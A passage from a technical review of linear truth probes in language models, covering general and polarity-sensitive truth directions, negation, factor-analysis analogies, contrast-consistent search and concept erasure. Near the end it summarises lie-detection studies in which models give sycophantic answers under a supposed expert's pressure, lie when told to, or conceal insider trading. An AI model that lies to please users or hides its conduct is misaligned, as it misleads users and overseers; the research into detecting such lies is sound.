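The AUROCs provide a rough check on the assumption that t_A and t_N are equally long. If they are, and the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both polarities, a cosine of −0.415 should turn an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements into about 0.19 on negated ones. The actual figure is 0.079, a more severe inversion. Either the scores of negated statements were less spread out, or true and false negated statements lay further apart than true and false affirmative ones. If the second explanation accounts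 for the whole gap, t_G and t_P are not orthogonal, and the squared length of t_P is about 2.2 times that of t_G, rather than 2.4 times. Under either explanation, t_P is clearly longer.

Vicidomini also looked for t_P without using polarity labels. He pooled the activation differences between paired true and false statements of both polarities and calculated the direction along which these differences extended furthest. At layer 15, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G. He presents this as evidence that t_P emerges from the geometry alone.

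The equation predicts the same result whenever t_P is longer than t_G, because the differences, which are multiples of t_A and t_N, then spread further along t_P. In a layer where t_G is longer, the same procedure should return t_G. It can therefore find an important truth direction without polarity labels, but someone still needs the labels to tell which direction it has found.

Layer 14 is halfway through this model. At the same relative depth in Llama-3.1-8B, t_G had already overtaken t_P. The difference could be due to model size, as in Marks and Tegmark's comparison, or to how the two models were trained. Vicidomini chose the layer for its performance on affirmative statements. That performance depends on the sum of t_G and t_P, so choosing a layer this way does not favor one where t_G is dominant.

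Bao and colleagues tested eight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They counted a probe as successful on negated statements if its AUROC was above 0.5. That is the right threshold for testing which direction is longer, at least for difference-of-averages probes, although it looked lenient earlier. The table shows how many of the six topics met this threshold when probes were trained on affirmative statements.

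| Models | Topics |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

By this reading, t_G was longer than t_P on more topics in the more capable models. The count of four for Llama-3.1-8B fits well with Poulis and colleagues' results, since Bao and colleagues probed the model around layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong and small differences between topics can determine which is stronger. But if their relative strength varies with the topic, a single t_G and t_P with fixed lengths describe any one topic only approximately.

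Bao and colleagues argue that the failures come from the language models rather than the probes, because some models have no consistent truth direction. They are right that the relative length of t_P is a property of the model, but a failed transfer does not show that a consistent direction is missing. In Vicidomini's small model, t_G worked well on the negated statements that the affirmative direction got wrong. To show that a model lacks a general direction, researchers would have to train probes on both affirmative and negated statements and find that they still fail on new topics.

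The shift from opposed to aligned does not depend only on how recent a model is or how deep the layer is. *Represented but misread* reports inverted probes in the newer base models OLMo 2 and Apertus, using activations from two thirds of the way through the network. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_G takes over well before that depth.

Whether a probe needs to account for polarity may also depend on the model. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes probes trained on both polarities and tested on fourteen new sets of statements, including sentences joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy peaked at layer 16, two layers later than for simple sentences. In Gemma-2-9B, only TTPD gave a clean signal, while an ordinary logistic probe's results fluctuated from layer to layer. Training on both polarities was apparently not enough for the ordinary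 probe in that model.

The direction t_G is called general because it holds across polarity, but it can fail when other things change. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens placed true and false statements inside short conversations and tested probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B. Probes trained on single statements did well when the conversation ended with the lie, but very poorly when a few more remarks followed it. TTPD had the same weakness. Ending every conversation with a fixed request to check it for lies improved accuracy a great deal, and even a fixed request to count letters improved it somewhat.

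Their method also depended on subtracting the average activation for each topic and conversation format. Someone with a single new statement has no such average, so even with the correct t_G, they would not know where along it to place the threshold between true and false.

Probes trained on simple statements can also do poorly on harder ones. Poulis and colleagues tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, well after t_G had overtaken t_P, a probe trained on these sentences had an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on a version with only two cities, which the model can judge without really counting, scored only 0.57 on the five-city lists.

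## What the second dimension encodes

The name "polarity-sensitive truth direction" describes how t_P behaves but not what information it carries. Some papers call it a polarity direction, which implies that it registers the word "not". The algebra rules this out and suggests that t_P tracks the truth of the base proposition. It is harder to tell whether a model actually evaluates that proposition, because several other properties of a sentence follow the same pattern.

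### Three contrasts in four sentences

The four Paris sentences differ in truth (τ), polarity (*p*), and a third label, *b*, which is +1 if the sentence's base proposition is true and −1 if it is false.

| Statement | Truth τ | Polarity *p* | Base proposition *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
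| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |

In every row, each label is the product of the other two, so τ = *bp*, *b* = τ*p* and *p* = τ*b*. Each label is −1 exactly when the other two differ, a relation called exclusive-or (XOR).

Since τ*p* equals *b*, the term τ*p* t_P in the previous section's equation is simply *b* t_P. With the effect of polarity written out separately, the equation becomes

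activation = *m* + τ t_G + *b* t_P + *p* v

where *m* is the average of all four versions and v is the direction along which affirmative and negated sentences differ, whether or not they are true. In the average of the two sentences about France, truth and polarity cancel, which leaves *m* + t_P. The two about Australia average *m* − t_P. So t_P is half the difference between the France sentences and the Australia sentences, and "not" occurs once in each pair.

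Vicidomini and Poulis and colleagues both call t_P the polarity direction, which confuses it with v, the shift that "not" adds to true and false sentences alike. Vicidomini recovered t_P from differences between true and false sentences of the same polarity, and that subtraction cancels v. Subtracting each polarity's average activation also removes v but leaves t_P untouched, so a probe trained on affirmative sentences can still classify negated ones backwards.

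### Three directions in Llama 2

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, looked for all three contrasts together. They took four versions of each city statement, read the activations at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, and computed the difference between the activations in every pair. They stacked the resulting six differences per city in a matrix, D. The labels show what changes in each kind of difference.

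| Pair | Truth | Base proposition | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| in France, not in France | changes | same | changes |
| in Australia, not in Australia | changes | same | changes |
| in France, in Australia | changes | changes | same |
| not in France, not in Australia | changes | changes | same |
| in France, not in Australia | same | changes | changes |
| not in France, in Australia | same | changes | changes |

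Each contrast changes in four of the six pairs, so the design favours none of them. Anything the four versions share, such as the name of the city, cancels out.

Each direction in activation space can be given a score: the spread of the differences in D along it minus the spread of the activations along it. The first eigenvector is the direction with the highest score. Each later eigenvector has the highest score among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. Subtracting the spread of the activations lowers the scores of directions that mainly reflect which city a sentence mentions.

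On cities held out from the calculation, the first eigenvector separated true from false statements, the second separated true from false base propositions, and the third separated affirmative from negated statements. The calculation required information about which four sentences belonged together, but not about which were true or negated.

Schouten and Bloem describe this as three orthogonal directions that together encode truth and polarity. The method always returns eigenvectors at right angles, and the averages of four kinds of sentence can span at most three dimensions, so the informative result is that each eigenvector matched one contrast, even on new cities. If t_G and t_P had pointed in similar directions, the eigenvectors would probably have mixed them. The separate direction for polarity also supports the conclusion from the algebra that t_P does something other than detect "not".

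The order of the eigenvectors suggests that truth was stronger than base truth at this layer. This seems inconsistent with Bao and colleagues' finding that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in the same model, though a difference in layer or the subtraction step might explain it. A large eigenvalue also does not mean that a contrast is important to the model. On a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, Schouten and Bloem's first eigenvector tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

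### Association, likelihood and base truth

"Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is in Australia" is false, but the first sentence also contains more closely associated place names and is more probable as text. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses their truth values, but it doesn't change the association between the names and doesn't necessarily change which sentence is more probable. Either association or probability could therefore produce t_P without any judgement about where Paris is.

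Marks and Tegmark suggested close association as a source of the opposed directions, and Garg shows that a simple classifier can learn such associations without a language model. A classifier built from decision trees had memorised some of the labelled city and country pairs. It scored 35% on the negated versions because each memorised pair now had the opposite label. A linear classifier that had learned almost nothing from the pairs stayed near chance, at 47%.

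Association explains the results for numbers less well. "Sixty-one" and "seventy-four" are equally associated in either order, yet the truth directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were opposed in LLaMA-2-13B. Those activations must therefore depend on the order of the numbers. They could encode whether the first number is larger than the second, or simply whether the sentence starts with a large number.

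Text probability is a more serious alternative explanation. Marks and Tegmark found that it correlates with truth even more strongly for Spanish words than in the cities data given earlier. For negated sentences, the correlation with base truth has the same size but the opposite sign.

| Statements | Correlation of log probability with truth | Implied correlation with base truth |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmative | 0.85 | 0.85 |
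| Cities, negated | −0.63 | 0.63 |
| Spanish words, affirmative | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Spanish words, negated | −0.89 | 0.89 |

Likelihood rises with base truth in both affirmative and negated sentences. The two share about 90% of their variance in affirmative Spanish sentences, which makes them very hard to tell apart. They share only about 40% in negated city sentences, so those sentences offer a better test.

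Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on affirmative Spanish sentences but worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability are negatively correlated. Marks and Tegmark conclude that models represent something about truth beyond the plausibility of text. This is a good argument that t_G is not likelihood, but it doesn't distinguish likelihood from t_P, because a probe that followed t_P would fail on the same sentences. Measuring the angle between the likelihood probe's direction and t_P would be more informative.

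For simple facts, "base proposition" correctly describes the pattern of signs, but it does not yet explain what the model computes.

### A by-product of truth and polarity

t_P might also have no function at all. Suppose a model had directions only for truth and polarity. Plotted along these two directions, the four sentences form the corners of a square, with the two France sentences at opposite corners. No straight line separates them from the Australia sentences, so no linear probe could read base truth. When a probe does read it, the model must have combined truth and polarity in some nonlinear step, or found base truth another way.

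Some interpretability researchers have claimed that models linearly represent the XOR of more or less arbitrary features, even when the result isn't useful. One experiment tested this on LLaMA-2-13B using a combination chosen to be useless. The experimenter put "Alice:" before half of Marks and Tegmark's city statements and "Bob:" before the rest, then trained linear probes on layer 14 activations at the full stop. One probe detected almost perfectly whether a sentence contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not". Another recovered the XOR of "not" and truth, which is base truth, even after the experimenter had subtracted separate averages for affirmative and negated sentences.

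Shuffling the model's weights removed the effect for "Alice" and "not". Probes could still detect each word, but for the XOR they did no better than the 75% accuracy possible by checking whether at least one of the words is present. The combination therefore depends on what the model learned, and high-dimensional activations alone are not enough to produce it.

Researchers who discussed the result proposed several explanations. One is that early layers might compute many combinations in advance, before the model has the context to determine which ones it needs. Another is that features might interfere, so that a model encodes one feature slightly differently when another is present. In that case, t_P would be a side effect of interference, and the truth direction would be t_G + t_P in affirmative sentences and t_G − t_P in negated ones, exactly as in the two-direction equation.

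Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, gives a worked example of how one useful computation can make others readable. He trained small networks to compute AND for every pair of 100 inputs, meaning that an output should be 1 only when both inputs are on. Each neuron gave each input a weight of roughly 0.1 or −0.25, then output the weighted sum plus a small constant, or zero if the total was negative. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups:

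- A: both weights positive
- B: only the first weight positive
- C: only the second weight positive
- D: both weights negative

The table uses a constant of 0.05 and ignores the other inputs.

| Inputs that are on | A | B | C | D | 4(A − B − C + D) | (20/3)(B + C − 2D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
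| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second-to-last column is AND, which the network learned, and the last is XOR, which its task didn't require but which can be read from the same neurons. Reading XOR takes larger weights (up to 13.3, compared with 4 for AND), which also amplify noise from the other inputs.

By-products of this kind should be small, as they were in the Alice experiment, where "not" accounted for the first principal component and "Alice" for the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. In early layers, however, t_P is large. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it explains almost four times as much truth-related variance as t_G, which is hard to explain if t_P is a by-product of truth. The by-product reading is more plausible for the small t_P that remains in later layers. The claim about arbitrary features is also unsettled. A preliminary attempt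 with a different model and the sentiment of product reviews reached at most 75%.

### A reader who misses the "not"

The survey processes give another way to interpret the pattern. If a positive score counts as agreement, three kinds of reader would respond to the Paris sentences as follows.

| Statement | Careful reader | Reader who misses "not" | Reader who agrees with everything |
|---|---|---|---|
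| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no | yes |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes | yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | no | yes |

The careful reader's answers match the signs along t_G, and the answers of the reader who misses "not" match the signs along t_P. Agreeing with everything adds the same amount to all four scores, so that amount becomes part of the average *m* and disappears when researchers centre the activations.

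Recoded acquiescence corresponds most closely to the *p* v term in the equation. It depends only on the item's key and the person's tendency to agree, whatever their level of the trait, just as *p* v depends on polarity alone. Acquiescence resembles t_P in that recoding gives it opposite signs on positively and negatively keyed items, but t_P separates true from false within each polarity.

This match is inferred from the algebra, not from an experiment comparing models with survey respondents, and it applies only to the pattern of scores, not their cause. It is also incomplete, because someone who misses a "not" presumably has only the wrong answer in mind, whereas an activation can also contain the right answer along t_G. A person who has judged the claim but not yet applied the negation may be a better comparison. Another difference is that in LLaMA-2-13B the truth directions were also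 opposed for "smaller than", which contains no "not". In a questionnaire, trouble with both opposites and negations would suggest carelessness.

### Which contrasts are basic

Because any two of the labels determine the third, labels alone cannot show which contrasts a model computes from which. It might represent truth and polarity, with base truth as a by-product. Or it might represent base truth and polarity and combine them to find the truth of the sentence. Both accounts allow exactly the same four average activations, and therefore the same t_G, t_P and v. (Deriving polarity from the other two is also possible on paper, but the model reads the word "not" directly.)

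Kretschmar, commenting on Bürger and colleagues' work, raised the related doubt that t_G might be a mixture of features, one of them the XOR of "is true" and "is French". In a training set with no French sentences, that feature would look just like truth, and the probe could then fail on French text. The same problem arises with t_P when the training set contains no negations. Bürger and colleagues' tests on new topics and realistic lies make a large hidden component of this kind less likely, but only for the kinds of change they tested.

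The order of computation is probably the best evidence. A model that derives truth from base truth must compute base truth first, so t_P should become strong before t_G does. If base truth were a by-product of truth, the order should be reversed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_P is strong first, and the shift from opposed to aligned directions in LLaMA-2-13B is consistent with that order. This is not proof, because t_G is already weakly present at layer 7, and because the measurements come from the end of the sentence, while the model may have done some of the computation at earlier tokens. The model also reads "not" before "France" in "Paris is not in France", so it does not need to judge the affirmative claim first.

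Models may learn in a similar order. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, 2025) describes toy networks that memorised individual factual associations within a few steps and learned to separate true from false linearly only much later. This fits the idea that association comes before truth, although a large model may not compute the two in the order that a small network learns them.

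Measures of geometry may not settle which contrast is basic. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) divides eight conditions into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and checks whether a classifier trained on some conditions works on those left out. Four sentences can be divided into equal groups in only three ways, which are the three contrasts. For truth, one check is to train on affirmative sentences and test on negated ones. The same check for base truth uses the same probe but reverses the labels of the negated sentences, so Vicidomini's AUROC of 0.079 for truth becomes 0.921 for base truth, and his cosine of −0.415 becomes +0.415. If the directions are at right angles, such scores mostly reflect the strongest contrast at that layer, which may not be the basic one.

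Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by shifting its activations along it. Marks and Tegmark did this while LLaMA-2-13B labeled affirmative statements about Spanish translations as true or false, using directions they had found with other statements. On their scale, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements as confidently true, or true statements as confidently false.

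| Source of the direction (difference of averages) | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative city statements | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Affirmative and negated city statements | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Training on both polarities largely cancels t_P, yet the effect did not weaken, so these answers seem to depend mostly on t_G. The likelihood direction also had a fairly strong effect, which complicates this conclusion and which Marks and Tegmark could not explain.

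Negated sentences would test t_P better than affirmative ones, because making the base proposition of an affirmative sentence look true should have the same effect as making the sentence itself look true. For example, one could shift the activation for "Paris is not in Australia" along t_P towards a true base proposition. If the model then applies the "not", it should become more likely to answer "false". If it uses the truth of the base proposition as the truth of the sentence, it should become more likely to answer "true". If t_P is an unused by-product, the answer should hardly change.

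## Factor models and their counterparts for probe scores

A questionnaire produces a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each item, and factor analysis explains the correlations between columns. Wording is a property of the columns, since an item is negatively worded for everyone who reads it. Researchers who train truth probes usually work with a table that has a row for each statement and a column for each number in the activation, so wording is a property of the rows. A factor of that table can reflect wording simply because half the rows contain "not", whereas the rows of a questionnaire table don't differ in wording. A survey model fitted directly to activations would therefore test something different from what it tests in a questionnaire.

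### Claims as respondents

A different table restores the parallel. Its rows are base propositions, or claims for short, including false ones such as "Paris is in Australia". Its columns are wordings, such as "is in", "is located in", "is not in" and "is not located in". Each cell holds the score that one fixed probe gives to that claim in that wording. Claims take the place of respondents, and wordings take the place of items.

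The activation equation in the previous section implies what these scores should look like. For claim *i* in wording *j*,

*s*ᵢⱼ = μⱼ + (*p*ⱼ*g* + *h*) *b*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

where μⱼ is the column's average, *p*ⱼ is +1 for an affirmative wording and −1 for a negated one, and *b*ᵢ is +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one. The numbers *g* and *h* are the probe's responses to t_G and t_P (*w* · t_G and *w* · t_P). The term *a*ᵢ is whatever raises a claim's score in every wording, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the remainder. This is the survey response equation with base truth as the trait and *p*ⱼ*g* + *h* as the loading.

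If the word "not" lowers the score of every negated statement by the same amount, only μⱼ changes, just as an item that few people endorse has a low average. Correlations between columns don't depend on the averages, so a uniform shift creates no factor.

The polarity-sensitive direction t_P changes the loadings to *h* + *g* for affirmative wordings and *h* − *g* for negated ones. For the probe that inverted in the earlier Paris example, they are 3.25 and 1.25. Both are positive, so the negated columns behave like reverse-keyed items that every respondent misread. A probe that works on both polarities has loadings with opposite signs.

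Acquiescence corresponds to *a*ᵢ. If the probe scored everything a little too high, that would again affect only the averages, so the push has to differ between claims while being the same in both polarities of each claim. Familiarity might cause such a push. If a language model's training data contains far more about Paris and France than about Lilongwe and Malawi, a probe might score both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" higher than the matching statements about Lilongwe.

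The table shows the covariances between columns for three hypothetical probes. Half the claims are true, *a* is unrelated to truth, and *A* is the variance of *a*. The scores in the negated columns have their signs reversed, as in recoding.

| Probe | Two affirmative wordings | Two negated wordings | One of each | Factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 1, *h* = 0, *A* = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | one |
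| *g* = 1, *h* = 0.5, *A* = 0 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | one |
| *g* = 1, *h* = 0, *A* = 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | two |

The covariance across polarities is 0.75 for both the second and third probes. One factor with loadings of 1.5 and 0.5 reproduces everything about the second probe, but no single factor can reproduce the third. So the second truth dimension in activations would appear in this table as unequal loadings rather than as a second factor. The counterpart of a method factor would be the push on individual claims.

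A single cause could, however, produce both the unequal loadings and the extra factor. The contribution of t_P takes only two values, +*h* for true claims and −*h* for false ones, but the properties that might explain it, such as the association between two names or the probability of the text, vary by degree. If a probe responds to association, the part of its response that correlates with truth will go into *h*, and the part that varies among equally true claims will go into *a*ᵢ.

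### A model to fit, and what can go wrong

The first difficulty is that a good probe separates true from false claims so widely that the truth label accounts for nearly all the covariance. With *g* = 3 and *A* = 0.25, the label accounts for 97% of the variance the columns share, so a researcher would probably conclude that one factor is enough. The remedy is to include the label in the model as an observed variable or to analyse true and false claims separately.

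In a separate analysis, *b*ᵢ is constant and disappears into the column averages. What remains is closer to a survey:

*s*ᵢⱼ = μⱼ + *p*ⱼλⱼ*r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

The trait *r*ᵢ is now how strongly the activations register that particular claim as true, or as false in the other group. It is unobserved, so the model has to estimate it. With three affirmative and three negated wordings, a researcher would leave the six trait loadings free, fix every raw loading on *a* at 1, and keep *r* and *a* uncorrelated. That uses 13 free parameters for 21 variances and covariances, which leaves 8 degrees of freedom. This is the random-intercept model for questionnaires, and it has the same alternatives. A model with two correlated factors, one for each polarity, would also use 13 parameters.

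Adding wordings such as "Paris lies outside France", which deny the claim without "not", would give a third group of columns and make a bifactor model easier to identify. Near-duplicates such as "is in" and "is located in" are less useful because their scores may correlate simply from the sentences being almost the same, as with the Rosenberg items about feeling useless and no good.

Shares of variance need more cautious interpretation here than in surveys. A survey measures how much people differ in self-esteem, but here the designer decides how many claims are true. With *g* = 1, *h* = 0 and *A* = 0.25, truth accounts for 80% of the common variance when half the claims are true and 59% when nine tenths are, even with the same language model and probe. The designer could also raise *A* by mixing famous and obscure claims. An index such as explained common variance would therefore depend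 on the dataset as much as on the model.

The wordings used to train a probe can also affect its scores. If the probe was trained on the affirmative form of a claim, its score on the negated form is not a fair test. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which uses probes to tell a model's correct attempts at a problem from its incorrect ones, keeps all attempts at one problem in the same fold of the data. The same rule would keep all wordings of a claim together. The columns would still not be equal, because a probe trained on "is in" and "is not in" has a direction fitted to those two wordings, which may therefore have higher loadings than the rest.

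*A Heckler in the Hidden State* also centres the activations within each problem. In a table with equally many affirmative and negated wordings, subtracting each claim's average would remove both *a*ᵢ and the contribution of t_P, since both are the same in every wording of a claim. This would help someone who wanted only t_G, but it would also remove the evidence about acquiescence.

### Studies that come close

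No published study appears to have fitted a confirmatory factor model to probe scores arranged by claim and wording. Researchers have fitted factor models to language models' answers and test results, treating whole models as respondents. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found five factors in 25 models' answers to 240 items. The same factors appeared after averaging each model's 15 runs, but the confirmatory fit did not meet the usual standards. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) fitted factor models of a self-regulated learning questionnaire to five language models' answers and found poor fit, with indices between 0.71 and 0.83.

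*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applied factor models to benchmark scores instead of answers. One model had a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance, and another had two large factors that accounted for 41% and 36%, so the number of dimensions depended on the choice of factor model here too. None of these studies shows how a single language model represents the same claim in different wordings.

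The nearest layout is in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025), which paired safe statements about social groups with harmful opposites. Each statement was followed by "Yes" in one version and "No" in another, so one probe gave four scores per pair. The paper's Contradiction Index is the product of the two "Yes" scores plus the product of the two "No" scores. If the "Yes" scores are 0.85 and 0.88 and the "No" scores are 0.15 and 0.12, the index is 0.77. With "Yes" scores of 0.92 and 0.14, it falls to 0.20.

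A high index can thus reflect agreement with both opposites, as acquiescence would produce, or rejection of both. A probe that gives every statement 0.5 also gets an index of 0.5, so the index mixes the two directions of bias with uncertainty. It also does not estimate how scores covary across pairs, which a factor model needs. Some of the pairs are not strict opposites, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".

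### Balancing and contrast pairs

Probe researchers have several methods that do part of what a factor model does. One is training on both polarities, which corresponds to using a balanced key in a questionnaire. A balanced key cancels acquiescence because every respondent answers both kinds of item. But a probe usually scores a new claim in only one wording, so influences other than truth that raise or lower the claim's score are not cancelled.

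Contrast-consistent search comes closer, because it scores every question twice. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, set it out, the method turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". From each "Yes" activation it subtracts the average of all "Yes" activations and divides by their spread, and it does the same for "No". It then trains a linear probe to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

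consistency = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]²

confidence = min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

where *p*(yes) and *p*(no) are the probe's outputs for the two texts. The final score for a question is the average of *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no).

Each step has a counterpart in survey analysis. Subtracting each answer's own average removes the difference between column averages. The final score reverse-codes the "No" column and averages it with the "Yes" column, which largely cancels a shift shared by both. The consistency penalty is large when the probe accepts both answers or rejects both, so it directly discourages acquiescence.

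Nothing in the method refers to truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, for every yes/no property of the questions, some probe that tracks the property reaches the minimum penalty. For example, a probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when a question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it does not. Both parts of its penalty would be zero. The proof shows only that such a probe exists. Training may not find it, and a linear probe may not be able to express it, so the practical importance of the result depends on experiments.

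Schouten and Bloem tested the two penalties together and separately on city statements. At layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, the full method reached 99% accuracy, the confidence penalty alone 98%, and the consistency penalty alone 70%. They explain the gap using the sum of the two activations in each pair, which captures what the two texts share, and the difference, which captures what changes. The consistency penalty favors directions along which the sums are small. But the sums are also small along any direction where activations barely vary, and the confidence penalty keeps the probe away from those directions.

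They conclude that the sums should be small relative to the spread of the activations, and their eigenvector method, described in the previous section, searches for directions with this property. Researchers use closely related sums and differences to separate acquiescence from the trait in a balanced questionnaire. The eigenvalues also help to check the data, as they do in exploratory factor analysis. On product reviews, one eigenvalue was clearly larger than the rest. On the datasets where contrast-consistent search gave unreliable results, the eigenvalues were closer in size, which suggests that the pairs differed in more than one respect.

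### The most prominent feature

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether methods that use no labels would find knowledge when another feature stood out more. They took activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. Accuracy on the reviews then fell to 50% for contrast-consistent search and for two simpler methods, principal component analysis and clustering. The simpler methods detected the added word instead, as did many of the 50 contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

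A more realistic version inserted a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A subtler version used topic classification, with a prompt in which Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the contrast-consistent probes reproduced Alice's wrong answers on companies while doing well on other topics, but the two simpler methods mostly stayed accurate. A logistic probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers.

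A direction that separates "Banana" reviews from "Shed" reviews has to depend on whether the word and the label go together, which is an exclusive-or of the two. Detecting the word alone isn't enough, because "Banana" appears in both versions of a review and its own effect cancels in the difference between them. Farquhar and colleagues mention the same possibility for Alice, since a probe for whether what she says matches the label would give identical results. The experiments therefore also add to the evidence that models encode combinations of features.

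The survey parallel is exploratory factor analysis, in which the first factor is the one that explains the most variance shared among the items. In Schmitt and Stults's simulation, 10% careless respondents were enough to make that factor a wording factor. Extracting more directions, as Schouten and Bloem do, makes the set more likely to include truth, but identifying it still requires labels.

### Erasing a property

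Concept erasure uses labels to remove a property from activations. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a probe to predict the property, deletes the component of every activation along the probe's direction, and repeats with a new probe trained on what is left. LEACE, a later method by Belrose and colleagues, needs one step. It gives the labeled groups the same average activation while changing the activations as little as possible. A linear probe fitted to the result predicts the group no better than one that ignores the activations.

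In a balanced set of statements, erasing polarity would remove v, the shift that "not" adds to true and false sentences alike, but leave t_P in place. A probe that inverted on sentences with "not" would therefore still invert.

Base truth is the property to erase, because erasing it removes t_P and leaves affirmative and negated statements with the same truth direction. This requires statements of both polarities, since with affirmative statements alone it would erase truth as well. Erasure also does not estimate how much variance each source contributes or show whether t_P was form or content. If t_P reflects knowledge that Paris belongs with France, erasing it discards that knowledge.

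### General and specific truth directions

The closest relative of a bifactor analysis is the work of Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They propose that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work across all subjects to some that work for only one. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and they tested five kinds of truth:

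- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether an action is wrong)

They also made two sets of lies. For the first set, sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with an introduction from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. If the model switched, they counted it as a lie. For the second set, they told the model in the prompt to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie.

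Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on both sets of lies. A probe trained on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. This resembles the failure on negation, because the labels in the inverted set have the opposite of their usual relation to literal truth. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues rightly conclude that failed transfer between two datasets does not rule out a common direction, just as a probe's failure on statements with "not" does not rule out t_G.

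To separate the directions, they used a staged version of INLP. They first trained probes on all the datasets together and removed five directions. They then removed three directions shared by the four kinds of truth other than ethical, and six shared by the definitional, empirical and fictional statements. Finally, they looked for four directions specific to each dataset. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test about concealing insider trading. The dataset-specific directions did well on their own data and were near chance elsewhere.

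Staged removal follows the logic of a bifactor model in that it takes out the shared part first and then describes what is left in each group. An important difference is that a factor model estimates the general and group loadings together, from covariances, while staged removal fits the general directions first, so they capture anything that helps across the pooled data. The number of directions also need not equal the number of factors, because a probe's direction can miss part of a feature, which the next probe can then find. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP is not an ideal way to erase a property, but they use it because it yields many accurate, orthogonal directions.

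They found intermediate cases by using LEACE to erase what predicted one kind of truth and then retraining probes on the others. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own data, but they transferred to some kinds of truth and failed completely on others. Directions therefore seem to be shared within subsets of the kinds of truth, and these subsets overlap. A bifactor model with one general factor and separate groups could not represent this overlap.

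Their most striking number concerns the similarity between probes. For two probes with weights *w*_A and *w*_B, they calculated

*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / √(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A × *w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer from one dataset to another almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The activations varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so the ordinary cosine mostly compares the probes along directions that make no difference to their scores.

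The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If the test dataset's own probe is nearly perfect, another probe whose scores correlate with its scores must also do well, so part of the 0.98 follows from arithmetic. The formula is therefore a good measure of agreement between probes but weaker evidence of a discovery about truth. It still shows that a small ordinary cosine between two truth directions doesn't prove they are unrelated.

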